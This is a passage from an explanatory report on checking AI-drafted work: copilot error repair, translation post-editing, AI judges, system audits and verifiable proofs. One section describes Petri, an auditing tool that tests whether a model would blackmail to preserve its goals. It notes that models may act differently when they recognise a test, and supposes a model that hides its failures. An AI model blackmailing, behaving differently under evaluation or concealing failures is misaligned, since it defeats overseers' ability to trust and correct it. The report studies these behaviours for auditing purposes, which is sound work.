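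Earlier studies of live use support this explanation. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* followed 122 physicians and found that access to drafts came with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, clinicians used 20% of the drafts and saved no time overall, but reported a lighter workload and less emotional exhaustion, possibly because editing is less tiring than writing.

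*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Afshar and colleagues in which clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians have to edit less than 30% of the content. Colleagues have told him that drafts already save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. A clinic could therefore offer drafts only for simple requests, as the NYU researchers suggest, which would also leave clinicians with fewer useless drafts to read.

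### Business reports

False references in business reports can get past even a large consultancy. In 2025, Deloitte produced a report for the Australian government about the system for penalising welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. After publication, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

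Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed its use of a generative AI model, and refunded part of the fee. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but deleting a false reference doesn't show that the claim it was cited for is right. As in *Leiske v. Kidd*, someone has to check whether any real source supports the claim.

Most AI-drafted business documents never reach an outside expert like Rudge. In a 2025 survey by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab, 40% of 1,150 US desk workers said that in the past month they had received "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to be useful. They estimated that each instance took almost two hours to deal with. If the sender saved half an hour by not checking the document, the company lost about an hour and a half overall. These times are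 the recipients' own estimates, and the recipients may sometimes have been wrong about whether AI wrote the document.

The sender may also have little reason to check. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a study of service workers who didn't validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Avianca's lawyers had a strong incentive to look up every case because exposing a false citation would help their client. A colleague who receives an internal report usually has nothing to gain from checking its claims and may assume the sender has already done so.

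## Repairing a faulty draft

A reviewer who finds a mistake has four main options: edit the draft by hand, ask the copilot to change it, start again with a better specification, or do the work without the copilot. The best choice depends partly on why the mistake happened.

### Working out what went wrong

In the billing example, the agent had the right plan but carried it out badly, because its code did not preserve the day the customer joined. In the sales example, the copilot misread an incomplete request when it divided by 12 for a shop that had opened in September. The later question about December staffing revealed a flaw in the request itself, which no change to the formula would have fixed.

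A reviewer can work out why a draft failed by comparing the copilot's method with the one they intended. If the method is right but the result is wrong, the copilot made a mistake in carrying it out. If the method is wrong, the copilot misread the request or had too little information. If the method and result both match what the reviewer intended but the draft still isn't useful, the reviewer has to ask for something else.

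All three kinds of failure are common. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and written faulty code in 18%. In 44% of the misreadings, the prompt had left out something important. One developer, for example, asked for pagination, meaning separate pages, and got endless scrolling.

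The cause is often unclear. In 27% of the episodes it could not be identified from the logs, and the AI judge that labelled the causes matched human experts only 72% of the time. The user and the copilot can also both contribute to the problem. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to label 249,834 conversations with Claude, and about half contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. In 42% of those, a vague request led to a wrong interpretation. The model alone caused the friction in 39%, and the user alone in 19%.

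A user who describes only the symptom may get the same mistake again. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) describes students whose copilot wrote code with the wrong column names. One student worked out that the real name began with a # sign and told the copilot to use "#current_players", which solved the problem. Another kept pasting in the error message and telling the copilot not to use columns that didn't exist, but never supplied the right name and gave up.

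### Grounded abstraction matching

Users who can't read code need another way to check how the copilot interpreted their request. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) presents a spreadsheet tool for these users, based on a technique called grounded abstraction matching. "Abstraction matching" means finding the wording and level of detail that will make the system do what the user wants. The tool helps users do this by translating its code into plain-language steps, which they can edit and send back. "Column sales divided by 12" in the sales example is one such step.

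Their main example is a table of astronauts, with each person's total hours in space and a list of their missions:

1. The user types "calculate average mission length".
2. A language model turns the request into Python code. The tool runs the code without showing it and adds a column of results.
3. A separate program analyses the code and translates it into standard phrases. Here the first step creates the new column, and the second divides the hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions.
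4. The user sees that the second step is wrong, because only Space Shuttle missions have "STS" in their names. They change it to count the commas in the list and add one.
5. The tool joins the edited steps into a new request, and the model writes new code.

The user in this example first suspects a mistake because some cells are empty. Astronauts who never flew on the Shuttle have no "STS" in their list, so the code divides by zero. But the mistake also affects rows that look normal. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on one Shuttle mission and one Soyuz mission, so the code would give an average of 3,307 hours instead of 1,653.5. Correcting the step fixes every row, including those a user would miss by only filling in the empty cells.

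The steps have to work as a request as well as an explanation. When Liu and colleagues sent them back unedited, the new code gave the same output about 85% of the time. In the other cases, the output changed although nobody had asked for a change.

In a test of the tool, 24 people each did three spreadsheet tasks. Half saw the translated steps, and the other half used a version that asked them to break the task into steps themselves and specify the type of result they expected. Everyone completed every task. The group with translated steps took about 33 minutes and the other group about 28, a difference that could be due to chance. The translated steps didn't significantly reduce the number of requests either.

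The two groups repaired mistakes differently. People who saw the translated steps recognised a partly correct answer and built on it 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group. On the two longer tasks, they started over 3 times, compared with 10 in the other group. One participant, who was counting New Orleans' Super Bowl wins, saw from the steps that the tool had used the "Host City" column and redirected it to "Winner".

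These counts come from a small group. The tables also had only about 25 rows, so both groups could check results by eye. The steps might help more with a table of 10,000 rows, but the study didn't test that.

### Choosing a repair

| Response | Cost | Risk of new errors | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit by hand | Grows with the number of changes | Low, if the changes are small and local | The user knows the fix and can make it |
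| Prompt again | Little typing, but a new draft to check | The copilot may alter parts that were right | The fix is easy to describe but tedious to make |
| Restart with a better specification | Loses the good parts, and needs a full check | New errors can appear anywhere | The whole approach is wrong |
| Work unaided | The full time for the task | The user's own mistakes | Explaining the task takes longer than doing it, or the copilot keeps failing |

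Re-prompting can take longer than it seems. Suppose a repair by hand takes 10 minutes, while a new prompt takes 2 minutes to write and run and 3 minutes to check. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, re-prompting takes an average of 5/p minutes, so it is faster than editing by hand only if p is above 50%. A user might reasonably expect that on the first attempt, but after two failures has reason to suspect that p is lower.

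In the conversations that Shao and colleagues studied, users reached a productive outcome 82% of the time when they challenged the model's reasoning and 77% of the time when they corrected a factual error. Rewording the same request was less successful. Users who challenged or corrected the model may have done well because they already knew what was wrong, so the figures don't prove that challenging the model is the better tactic. An outcome counted as productive if the exchange led to clarification, refinement or learning, so the final answer could still contain mistakes.

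Corrections may work better when they state a condition that the user can check in the next draft. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, found this pattern in a few published accounts of people building software with AI. Peldi Guilizzoni, founder of a company that makes a tool for sketching screen layouts, wrote six prompts without getting the interface he wanted. He then attached a sketch and got a satisfactory result within two attempts. For the billing program, "a customer who joined on 31 January pays on 31 March" is a more useful correction than "the dates are still wrong" because it specifies what the agent should change and the developer can test it.

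A restart makes more sense when the approach itself is wrong. The new specification should include whatever the failed attempts revealed, or the next draft may go wrong in the same way. Tang and colleagues found that 52% of sessions that followed a troubled one in the same project also had problems, compared with 34% of those that followed a trouble-free one. The difference may be partly because some projects are harder, but a new session also can't fix a gap in the instructions that the user hasn't noticed.

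It is hard to tell how often people finish the work themselves, because they rarely say so. Only 9% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' data had a visible resolution. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected; in 5.5%, the developer took over; and in 3%, the agent corrected itself unprompted. Takeovers were most common when the agent had done more than the developer asked, probably because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to reverse. *Commenting with Copilot* (2026) cites research by Padurean and colleagues in which students edited more by hand as tasks became more complex.

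Some drafts aren't worth repairing. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 agent-written fixes that developers had rejected. The most common reason for rejection was that the fix had become less relevant by the time anyone dealt with it.

### Fixes that break something else

A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, gave six models 542 short programming tasks, then made seven further requests for each, such as adding input checks. After every reply, they reran the original tests. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs passed fewer tests at the end than at the start.

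In a sample of 384 failures, 56% came from new code that conflicted with existing code, while only 21% came from lost context. One frequent fault was a new check so strict that it rejected input the program had previously accepted.

Only one remedy helped every model. After each change, a program reran the old tests. If the results had got worse, the program gave the model the last version that passed and let the model try once more. This raised DeepSeek-V3's final score from 75.8% to 87.9%. The gain is probably larger than a user could expect, because the same tests triggered the retry and produced the score. But a user can do something similar by saving the last good version and repeating the earlier checks after each fix. For a document, the user can compare the two versions and check every passage that changed.

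The models in that experiment are old, and they were asked to add features rather than repair faults. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) examined repairs to code that sets up servers and cloud services. In 28.5% of 5,968 cases, at least one security check switched back and forth between passing and failing over successive AI fixes. About 37% of regressions later disappeared, usually in the next round, but new ones kept appearing after the third round.

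Other recent tests found much less damage. In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026), coding agents averaged between 0.33 and 3.33 rounds of correction per project and seldom broke anything that had worked. Sato gave two current models a requirement, then a different request, and checked whether the requirement still held. It did in all 23 trials that Sato could judge. Even if those trials are typical, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%, which matters to someone who makes dozens of changes.

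### When to stop asking

*Does Fixing Break Security?* suggests stopping repairs after two consecutive rounds that each raise the share of passed checks by less than half a percentage point. Most users don't have such a score, but they can notice when the same fault returns or each fix creates a new one.

Long attempts by agents are also a bad sign. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), 80% of the successful attempts by an agent called OpenHands ended within 25 rounds, while 80% of its failed attempts ended within 54. These rounds were the agent's own working steps, so the numbers don't apply to a person's prompts. They do suggest that an attempt running much longer than usual is more likely to be failing.

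People sometimes give up on correcting a draft for reasons other than the copilot's limitations. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), some users said they started a new conversation or switched to another model when corrections failed. Inexperienced users were especially likely to give up, and several hadn't known they could give the chatbot feedback.

Persistence also has limits when the user can't judge the result. Sato describes a beginner who rebuilt an application three times because she couldn't read the code well enough to see what had broken. Such a user can keep restarting, but probably can't edit the code by hand or write the program unaided, and may need help from someone who can read it.

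### Post-editing in translation

Translators have been correcting machine drafts for much longer than most other professionals, and they call the work post-editing. In light post-editing, the translator makes the text understandable and accurate but leaves clumsy wording alone. Full post-editing should produce a text as good as a human translation. A company checking whether a foreign lease lets it leave early may need only a light edit, but a version for its lawyers needs a full one.

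ISO's *Translation services* (2017), better known as ISO 18587, is the international standard for this work. It sets requirements for full post-editing and for post-editors' skills. *Post-Editing of Machine Translation Output (ISO 18587:2017)*, a guide by the translation company Ciklopea, also lists light post-editing, but ISO's own summary mentions only full post-editing. The standard applies only to machine translation, and ISO has marked it for revision.

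Translation researchers distinguish three kinds of effort in post-editing. Temporal effort is the time the editing takes. Technical effort is typing, deleting and moving text. Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to find a problem and decide what to do about it.

The best-known measure of editing is the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER. An editor corrects the machine's draft with as few changes as possible, and the score is the number of changes relative to the length of the text. Language Log, a blog about linguistics, gives the formula:

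HTER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions + shifts) / words in the reference

The reference here is the corrected text, and a shift moves a word or phrase to another place. Suppose a machine translates a sentence from a lease like this:

> The landlord repairs the ceiling and tenant everything else repairs.

The editor changes it to:

> The landlord repairs the roof and the tenant repairs everything else.

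The editor replaced "ceiling" with "roof", inserted "the" and moved "repairs". That makes three edits in a corrected sentence of 11 words, so HTER is 3/11, or 27%.

*A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, 2006) found that HTER agreed more closely with people's judgements of translation quality than BLEU, an automatic score based on a comparison with reference translations. *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues) describes HTER as by far the most widely used measure of its kind, but questions its use as a gold standard.

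A repair can be hard even when its HTER is low. Suppose another sentence in the draft reads "The tenant may end the lease after 1 April 2027", where the original has "on" instead of "after". The editor changes one word out of ten, for an HTER of 10%. But the draft reads well, so the editor can find the mistake only by comparing it closely with the original. The faults in the sentence about repairs are easier to notice, although its HTER is nearly three times as high.

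A perfect draft has an HTER of zero, but the translator still has to read it against the original to know that it is perfect. HTER also leaves out changes that the translator tries and then undoes. It can overstate the work too, since replacing a company's name 40 times adds at least 40 edits to the count but may take a single command.

### Editing AI-written abstracts

The experiment by Hazra and colleagues shows how people edit when the draft is already readable. They had GPT-4o write new abstracts for 45 published computer science papers. 297 people with a background in the subject each edited three abstracts, either the published versions or the AI's. Half the editors were told nothing about the source. All of them could consult extracts from the papers and earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their work. Three reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one and decided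 by majority whether to accept it.

| Source of the abstract | Did the editor know? | Average edit distance | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Edit distance is the smallest number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. Unlike HTER, it has no separate category for shifts, so moving a sentence to the start of the abstract can count as hundreds of edits. That could explain part of the gap between human and AI abstracts. Hazra and colleagues interviewed only six people, but editors of human-written abstracts described rearranging them, while editors of AI-written ones talked more about simplifying the language.

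Editors who knew that an abstract came from an AI had more of their work accepted than those who didn't, although they made slightly fewer changes. Both differences could be due to chance. If the difference in acceptance is real, the editors who knew probably chose their changes better.

Most of the AI's style remained after editing. A detection tool still classified 82% of the AI-written abstracts as AI-generated when the editor didn't know the source, and 77% when the editor did. Hazra and colleagues had checked the extracts for accuracy but hadn't planted any mistakes in the abstracts, so the experiment can't show whether the editors who changed least had good drafts or overlooked faults.

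## Dividing the work between human review and automated auditing

People use the word "audit" for several different activities. In a clinic with an AI scribe, for example, the clinician reads and corrects the draft note after each consultation, which is user review. Another AI model may compare the note with the transcript and flag possible errors, which is an automated check of one output. Before the clinic bought the scribe, someone may also have tested whether it makes more mistakes when patients have strong accents, which is an audit of the whole system.

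Automated checks of code include tests and static analysis. Tests run the code and compare the result with the expected one. Static analysis searches the code for known kinds of faults without running it. AI judges can check documents as well as code.

An audit might show that a third of an AI scribe's notes contain an error. Clinicians can use that rate to decide how carefully to read, but it doesn't identify which notes are wrong. A clinician who corrects notes one at a time may never notice that the notes are worse for patients with strong accents, because the pattern shows up only across many notes.

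| | User review | Automated check of one output | Audit of a whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One draft | One draft | A model or product, across many outputs |
| Standard | What the user wants, including what the prompt leaves unsaid | Tests, rules or instructions that someone wrote in advance | Benchmark answers or an organisation's principles |
| Who knows the intent | The user | The author of the check, who may have written down only part of it | Auditors know the general purpose, but not what each user will want |
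| Timing | Before the user accepts the draft | Soon after drafting, and again after each change | Before launch, and again when the system changes |
| Coverage | As much as the user has time to read | Potentially every draft, but only certain faults | A sample of situations |
| Cost | A skilled person's time for each draft | Work to set up, then often cents per draft | A large project whose results serve many users |
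| Typical misses | Rare errors and plausible wrong statements | Unstated requirements and, for AI judges, omissions | The mistake in today's draft, and situations nobody tried |
| Who answers for the result | The person who accepts the draft | The person or organisation that relies on the check | The organisation that builds or deploys the system |

### Audits of whole systems

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) describe an audit that a company's own staff carry out before a product's launch. The staff check the product against the company's declared principles, such as avoiding unfair bias. A product can perform well and still fail the audit, just as a power plant can run reliably and still pollute. Raji and colleagues also argue that the organisations behind an algorithm must answer for its effects, because the algorithm is not a moral or legal agent.

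Their framework is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors work out what the product is for and whom it could harm, find out who builds it and how, and gather documents such as records of the training data. They then test the product and compare the results with the principles. The findings can lead the company to abandon the product.

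This kind of audit needs the company's cooperation. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) points out that SMACTR assumes access to engineers and design documents, whereas it audited the social network from outside with only part of the code. A clinic that buys a scribe usually has even less information and can only test what the product does. Internal auditors have more access, but they work for the company whose product they audit.

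AI agents now do some of the testing. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, examines how a model behaves in long simulated conversations. The researcher starts with a question, such as whether a model would use blackmail to preserve its goals, and designs a scenario in which it could. Petri automates later steps, such as running the conversations and scoring them. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute used an early version in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

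These tests can mislead if the model recognises them as tests and changes its behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore made the scenarios more realistic and added 70 new ones. According to Anthropic, a later add-on runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model has in real use. Anthropic has since handed Petri over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

However realistic the scenarios are, the results describe a model's tendencies. If Petri showed that a model often hides its failures, a developer would have good reason to check the model's summaries against its code. The developer would still have to do that check to learn whether the summary of the billing change was right.

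### Audits by users

Professional auditors can't foresee every way people will use a system, so some audits recruit ordinary users. In user-engaged auditing, these users try to provoke harmful behaviour and report what they find. This differs from user review because they need the output only for the audit.

In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 users spent three weeks looking for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They could compare images from different prompts side by side, read each other's findings, and write reports for others to discuss and verify. In an earlier session, one user asked for "An African man and his car", suspected a bias in how the model paired objects with people, and tried the same prompt with different locations. Another found it easier to spot biases in pictures of familiar jobs. Generative AI practitioners found the reports helpful,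 but their opinions don't show how many harms the users missed.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping assistant, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. One AI component suggested messages to send, such as a request for supplements to replace a mother's blood sugar medication. Another flagged possible failures in the conversation, and a third drafted the report. The students decided what to send, whether a flag was right and what to submit.

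With AI help, the students' average success rate in provoking a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. They also tried more types of attack, an average of 3.3 each instead of 2.5. However, only 38 of the 71 students tried more types, and the group as a whole covered the same ones with or without help. The students judged for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, and the AI's verdict may have influenced them, so some of the rise in success rate could come from a change in what they counted as a failure.

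The students changed little of what the AI gave them. The AI flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, and in 96% of those the students recorded the same type of failure as the AI. The 96% overstates their agreement, because the students counted only 51 of the 310 exchanges as successful attacks. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. One student said that with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

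The suggested messages seem to have left more of the thinking to the students. Some used them as a starting point for their own, though six said the suggestions had narrowed their ideas. A flag or a finished report is easier to approve without thinking than a suggested message, so when an audit needs an independent human judgement, the reviewer should record it before seeing the AI's verdict.

### Code that passes its tests

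Automated tests and human review often give different results for the same work. In March 2026, METR published a comparison based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source projects and each fix is graded by running tests. Four maintainers, who help decide what goes into these projects, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told who had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, but METR estimates that maintainers would not merge about half of those that passed.

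That estimate includes an adjustment for disagreement among maintainers. METR showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. It then divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores.

The 68% is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human-written changes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so a model with a score of 34% could have an adjusted score from 43% to 63%. METR's published ranges leave out this uncertainty.

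Some of the rejected changes had bugs that the tests didn't catch, or broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

The tests rarely rejected a valid fix. METR also had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix among them for only one problem. A failure was therefore good evidence that a change needed work, while a pass was weak evidence that a maintainer would accept it. People had screened this benchmark for unfair tests, so a failure may be weaker evidence in an ordinary project.

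METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 gives a rough idea of how much work can remain after code passes automated tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the original developers' tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. The four that had passed all needed more tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the 78 minutes the original developers typically spent on a task.

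Both studies gave the agents one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompts could prevent many of the problems. The newest model in either study is also more than a year old. But the gap remains, since none of the six models in Epoch AI's November 2026 results met its standard for staff work.

### What AI judges miss

Tests need an exact expected result, which is hard to specify for most documents. An AI judge can work from looser instructions, but Fox and colleagues found that judges have trouble with omissions. The researchers prepared clinical notes that recorded the important facts from a consultation. They made copies with one fact missing, added or altered, and checked whether a judge scored each copy lower than the original.

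With ties counted as half a success, guessing would give a success rate of 50%. Eight versions of the judge scored 79% to 94% on added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% on omissions.

A clinic has no complete version of a note to compare it with, so its judge has to decide whether to flag each note without one. The version of the judge that did best in the paired test flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Another version flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of complete ones. Rewording the instructions, asking the judge eight times and using software to optimise the prompt all failed to produce a useful detector.

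Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission leaves nothing in the note for the judge to examine. The judge can compare a wrong dose in the note with the transcript, but if the note leaves out an allergy to clindamycin, the question "Is anything missing?" doesn't direct the judge to it. A judge that first lists the facts in the transcript can then check whether the note records the allergy.

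The researchers tried this in two ways. The first method uses separate steps to list the facts, grade their importance and check each one, and flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second prompts a single model to list and check the facts, with more room for reasoning, and flags any note that gets less than full marks.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flags | 24.6% | 36.9% |
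| Complete notes that it wrongly flags | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | About $0.05 |
| What the clinician sees | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

The list accounts for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary judge ranked 57% of the omission pairs correctly. Giving it the list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 63%, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%. An overall score can hide a serious omission, because one missing allergy among 38 facts barely changes the average.

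A clean result from either method should not reassure a clinician much. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. The single prompt would flag about 37 of them, along with about 56 of the 900 complete notes. The 63 faulty notes it missed would make up about 7% of the unflagged notes, compared with 10% of all notes.

The single prompt also raised far more false alarms on real notes from commercial scribes. It flagged 85.1% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those in which an earlier AI review had confirmed no error, though some of the latter may also have contained errors. Real notes leave out more facts than the notes prepared for the experiment, so the original threshold was too sensitive for them. With a new threshold, the figures fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. A clinic would have to set its own threshold using notes that people had already checked.

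Checking for missing facts also does little to catch invented ones, since a note can include every fact in the transcript and still add a false allergy. The method with separate steps was worse than all eight ordinary judges at ranking notes with added or altered content. A clinic that used this method would need another check for those errors.

People may not be much better than AI at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues note that physicians in the patient message experiment caught about a quarter to a third of omissions, similar to the share the two AI methods caught. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but an imperfect AI check could still help a clinician who would otherwise miss most omissions.

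### Combining AI reviewers

Several AI reviewers together can catch more errors than one alone. Litvak tested this with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 at about 30 cents per paper, and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

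The experiment did not measure false positives, which are comments about errors that aren't there. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers. Many of the other comments may be wrong, but some may describe real flaws in the original papers. Checking all 512 would take a person 17 hours at two minutes each. The 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments in total, presumably with many duplicates, so a team that pooled the systems' findings would need a way to merge and rank them.

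More comments did not always mean more errors caught. Another version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and caught 66 errors, five fewer than the version that made 512. A team choosing an AI reviewer needs to know how many of the reviewer's comments are right as well as how many errors it finds.

### Shared blind spots

A second checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. All 11 systems missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions, which suggests that current models share a weakness in detecting omissions. If the systems' misses had been unrelated, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been less than 1 in 6,000.

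Switching to another company's model may not remove the weakness on omissions either. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a Gemini judge instead of a GPT one, it correctly ranked over 95% of the pairs with added or altered content, but 55% of the pairs with omissions in one test and 68% in the other.

The risk is greatest when a model checks its own work. Gordon and colleagues warn against relying only on a language model to audit itself, citing the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* who asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had given him were real. The billing agent's tests had a similar weakness, because they failed to account for the same payment as its code.

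Park and colleagues used versions of Gemini 2.5 for both the shopping assistant and the AI that flagged its failures. If the two shared a blind spot, the flags would not have revealed it, and the students might not have noticed it either. Practitioners they interviewed raised the same concern and wanted to test the auditing agents too. One said their job was now to manage the agents that look for failures.

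A checker is more useful if it has information that the drafting model lacked. For the billing change, a developer could write the expected payment dates before looking at the agent's tests. In the clinic, a judge could list the facts from the transcript before seeing the note, as in the method with separate steps. Either approach can still fail if the request or transcript is wrong.

### When a proof replaces most of the review

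In mathematics, software can sometimes do nearly all the checking. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. The communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day after several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

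People still have to check that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis means what mathematicians intend. The hypothesis is that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every number at which the zeta function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

Suppose someone had mistakenly limited the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to numbers with a real part greater than 1. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the statement would be trivially true. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but that proof would have no bearing on the actual hypothesis.

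This kind of mistake is easier to catch if people publish the formal statement before anyone has a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that they contributed to Mathlib, where others could examine it. A reviewer also has to confirm that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, which Lean can list, and trust the small program that checks the steps.

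Some software teams use proofs in a similar way. Lean's website describes how Amazon Web Services checks Cedar, its language for writing access rules. Engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove that the model has certain security properties. They then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proofs apply only to the model, so the engineers need these tests to find where the production code behaves differently.

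The billing rule is also simple enough to state exactly:

payment day = the smaller of the joining day and the number of days in the month

For a customer who joined on the 31st, this gives 28 February in an ordinary year, then 31 March. A program can check the rule thoroughly without a proof. If one customer joined on each day of January, their monthly payments over four years would fall on 1,488 dates in total, and a program can test them all in moments. But if the company also wants to avoid charging people on Sundays, the code could pass every test and still be wrong, because nobody put that requirement in the rule.

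### Assigning each check

A team can assign each check by asking how anyone would recognise the right answer. If someone can state the answer exactly, software should do the check. An AI judge can answer a specific question about a document, provided someone has measured its accuracy on similar work. A person should handle anything that depends on unstated intent and make any decision that someone will have to answer for.

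| Question | Who or what checks | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does each payment fall on the right day? | Software | A person can write the rule, and a program can test every date |
| Did the agent change any file outside the billing code? | Software | The list of changed files settles it |
| Does the clinical note record every allergy in the transcript? | AI first, then the clinician | The AI can look for each allergy, but will miss some |
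| Does this court decision support the argument? | AI finds the passage, then the lawyer decides | The answer depends on the facts of the client's case |
| Does the lease summary cover everything the decision needs? | The manager makes the list, then AI checks the summary against it | Only the manager knows what the decision depends on |
| Is monthly billing what the company wants? | A person at the company | The code can't show what the company wants |

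The automated checks should usually run first, because they can send a faulty draft back before anyone spends time reviewing it. When a draft passes, the reviewer should skip only the work that the check has done reliably. Once software has tested all 1,488 payment dates, the developer doesn't need to recalculate them by hand. But a clinician whose AI judge finds no missing allergy still has to look for one, because even the better of Fox and colleagues' two methods missed almost two thirds of the notes with omissions. Companies that replace human review with AI review likewise need to know what their AI reviewers miss before they stop reading the work themselves.

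## Designing copilots whose output can be checked

Many drafts still need a person's judgement, and the copilot's design affects how long that judgement takes. In Lijo's model, halving the time it takes to find a mistake halves the share of mistakes that go undetected. A copilot can help by showing how it reached a result, linking claims to sources or marking doubtful passages. It can also make users stop and think before they accept a draft. In tests of these features, users liked several that did not make them more accurate, and one feature led them to miss more mistakes.

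### The ten principles

Gordon and colleagues drew up their ten design principles during and after a workshop at Microsoft in 2023. The table groups them by purpose.

| Purpose | Principles | One of the paper's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Show the work | Teach users to write effective prompts; use visuals as well as text; let users choose between several options | LEAP, an editor that previews several pieces of generated code |
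| Link to evidence | Cite reliable sources; connect parts of the output to the prompt or source document | nl2spec, which turns a written requirement into a logical formula and matches parts of the formula to phrases in the requirement |
| Direct attention | Point users to the most likely errors | A search tool that colours measurements by the model's confidence |
| Add an independent check | Don't rely only on the model to check itself; involve two or more people; use tools made for checking human work | FxD, a debugger for spreadsheet formulas |
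| Respect the user's time | Make sure the tool is worth the time people spend on it each week | None, but the paper borrows the idea from work on formal proofs of software |

The independent checks are meant to address the blind spots that AI reviewers share. A formula debugger, for example, works differently from the model that wrote the formula, so it is less likely to repeat the model's mistake. Slowing users down is not one of the ten principles, although choosing between several options may have that effect.

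### Helper columns in a spreadsheet

*ColDeco* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lets users check generated spreadsheet calculations without reading the code. In the paper's example, an analyst wants a column of people's initials and asks the copilot to join the first character of each part of the name. The first few results look right.

ColDeco describes the code in plain language as taking the first letter of the first, middle and last names. This description matches the request, so translating the code into plain steps, as grounded abstraction matching does, doesn't expose a mistake. But ColDeco also groups the rows by how the code behaves on them and shows one row from each group. Nine rows have correct initials, and the other two, including William Smith's, are blank.

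To find out why, Kim splits the calculation into helper columns, which show the result of each step.

| Step | Christopher Michael Fleming | William Smith |
|---|---|---|
| First letter of first name | C | W |
| First letter of middle name | M | Empty |
| First and middle letters joined | CM | Empty |
| First letter of last name | F | S |
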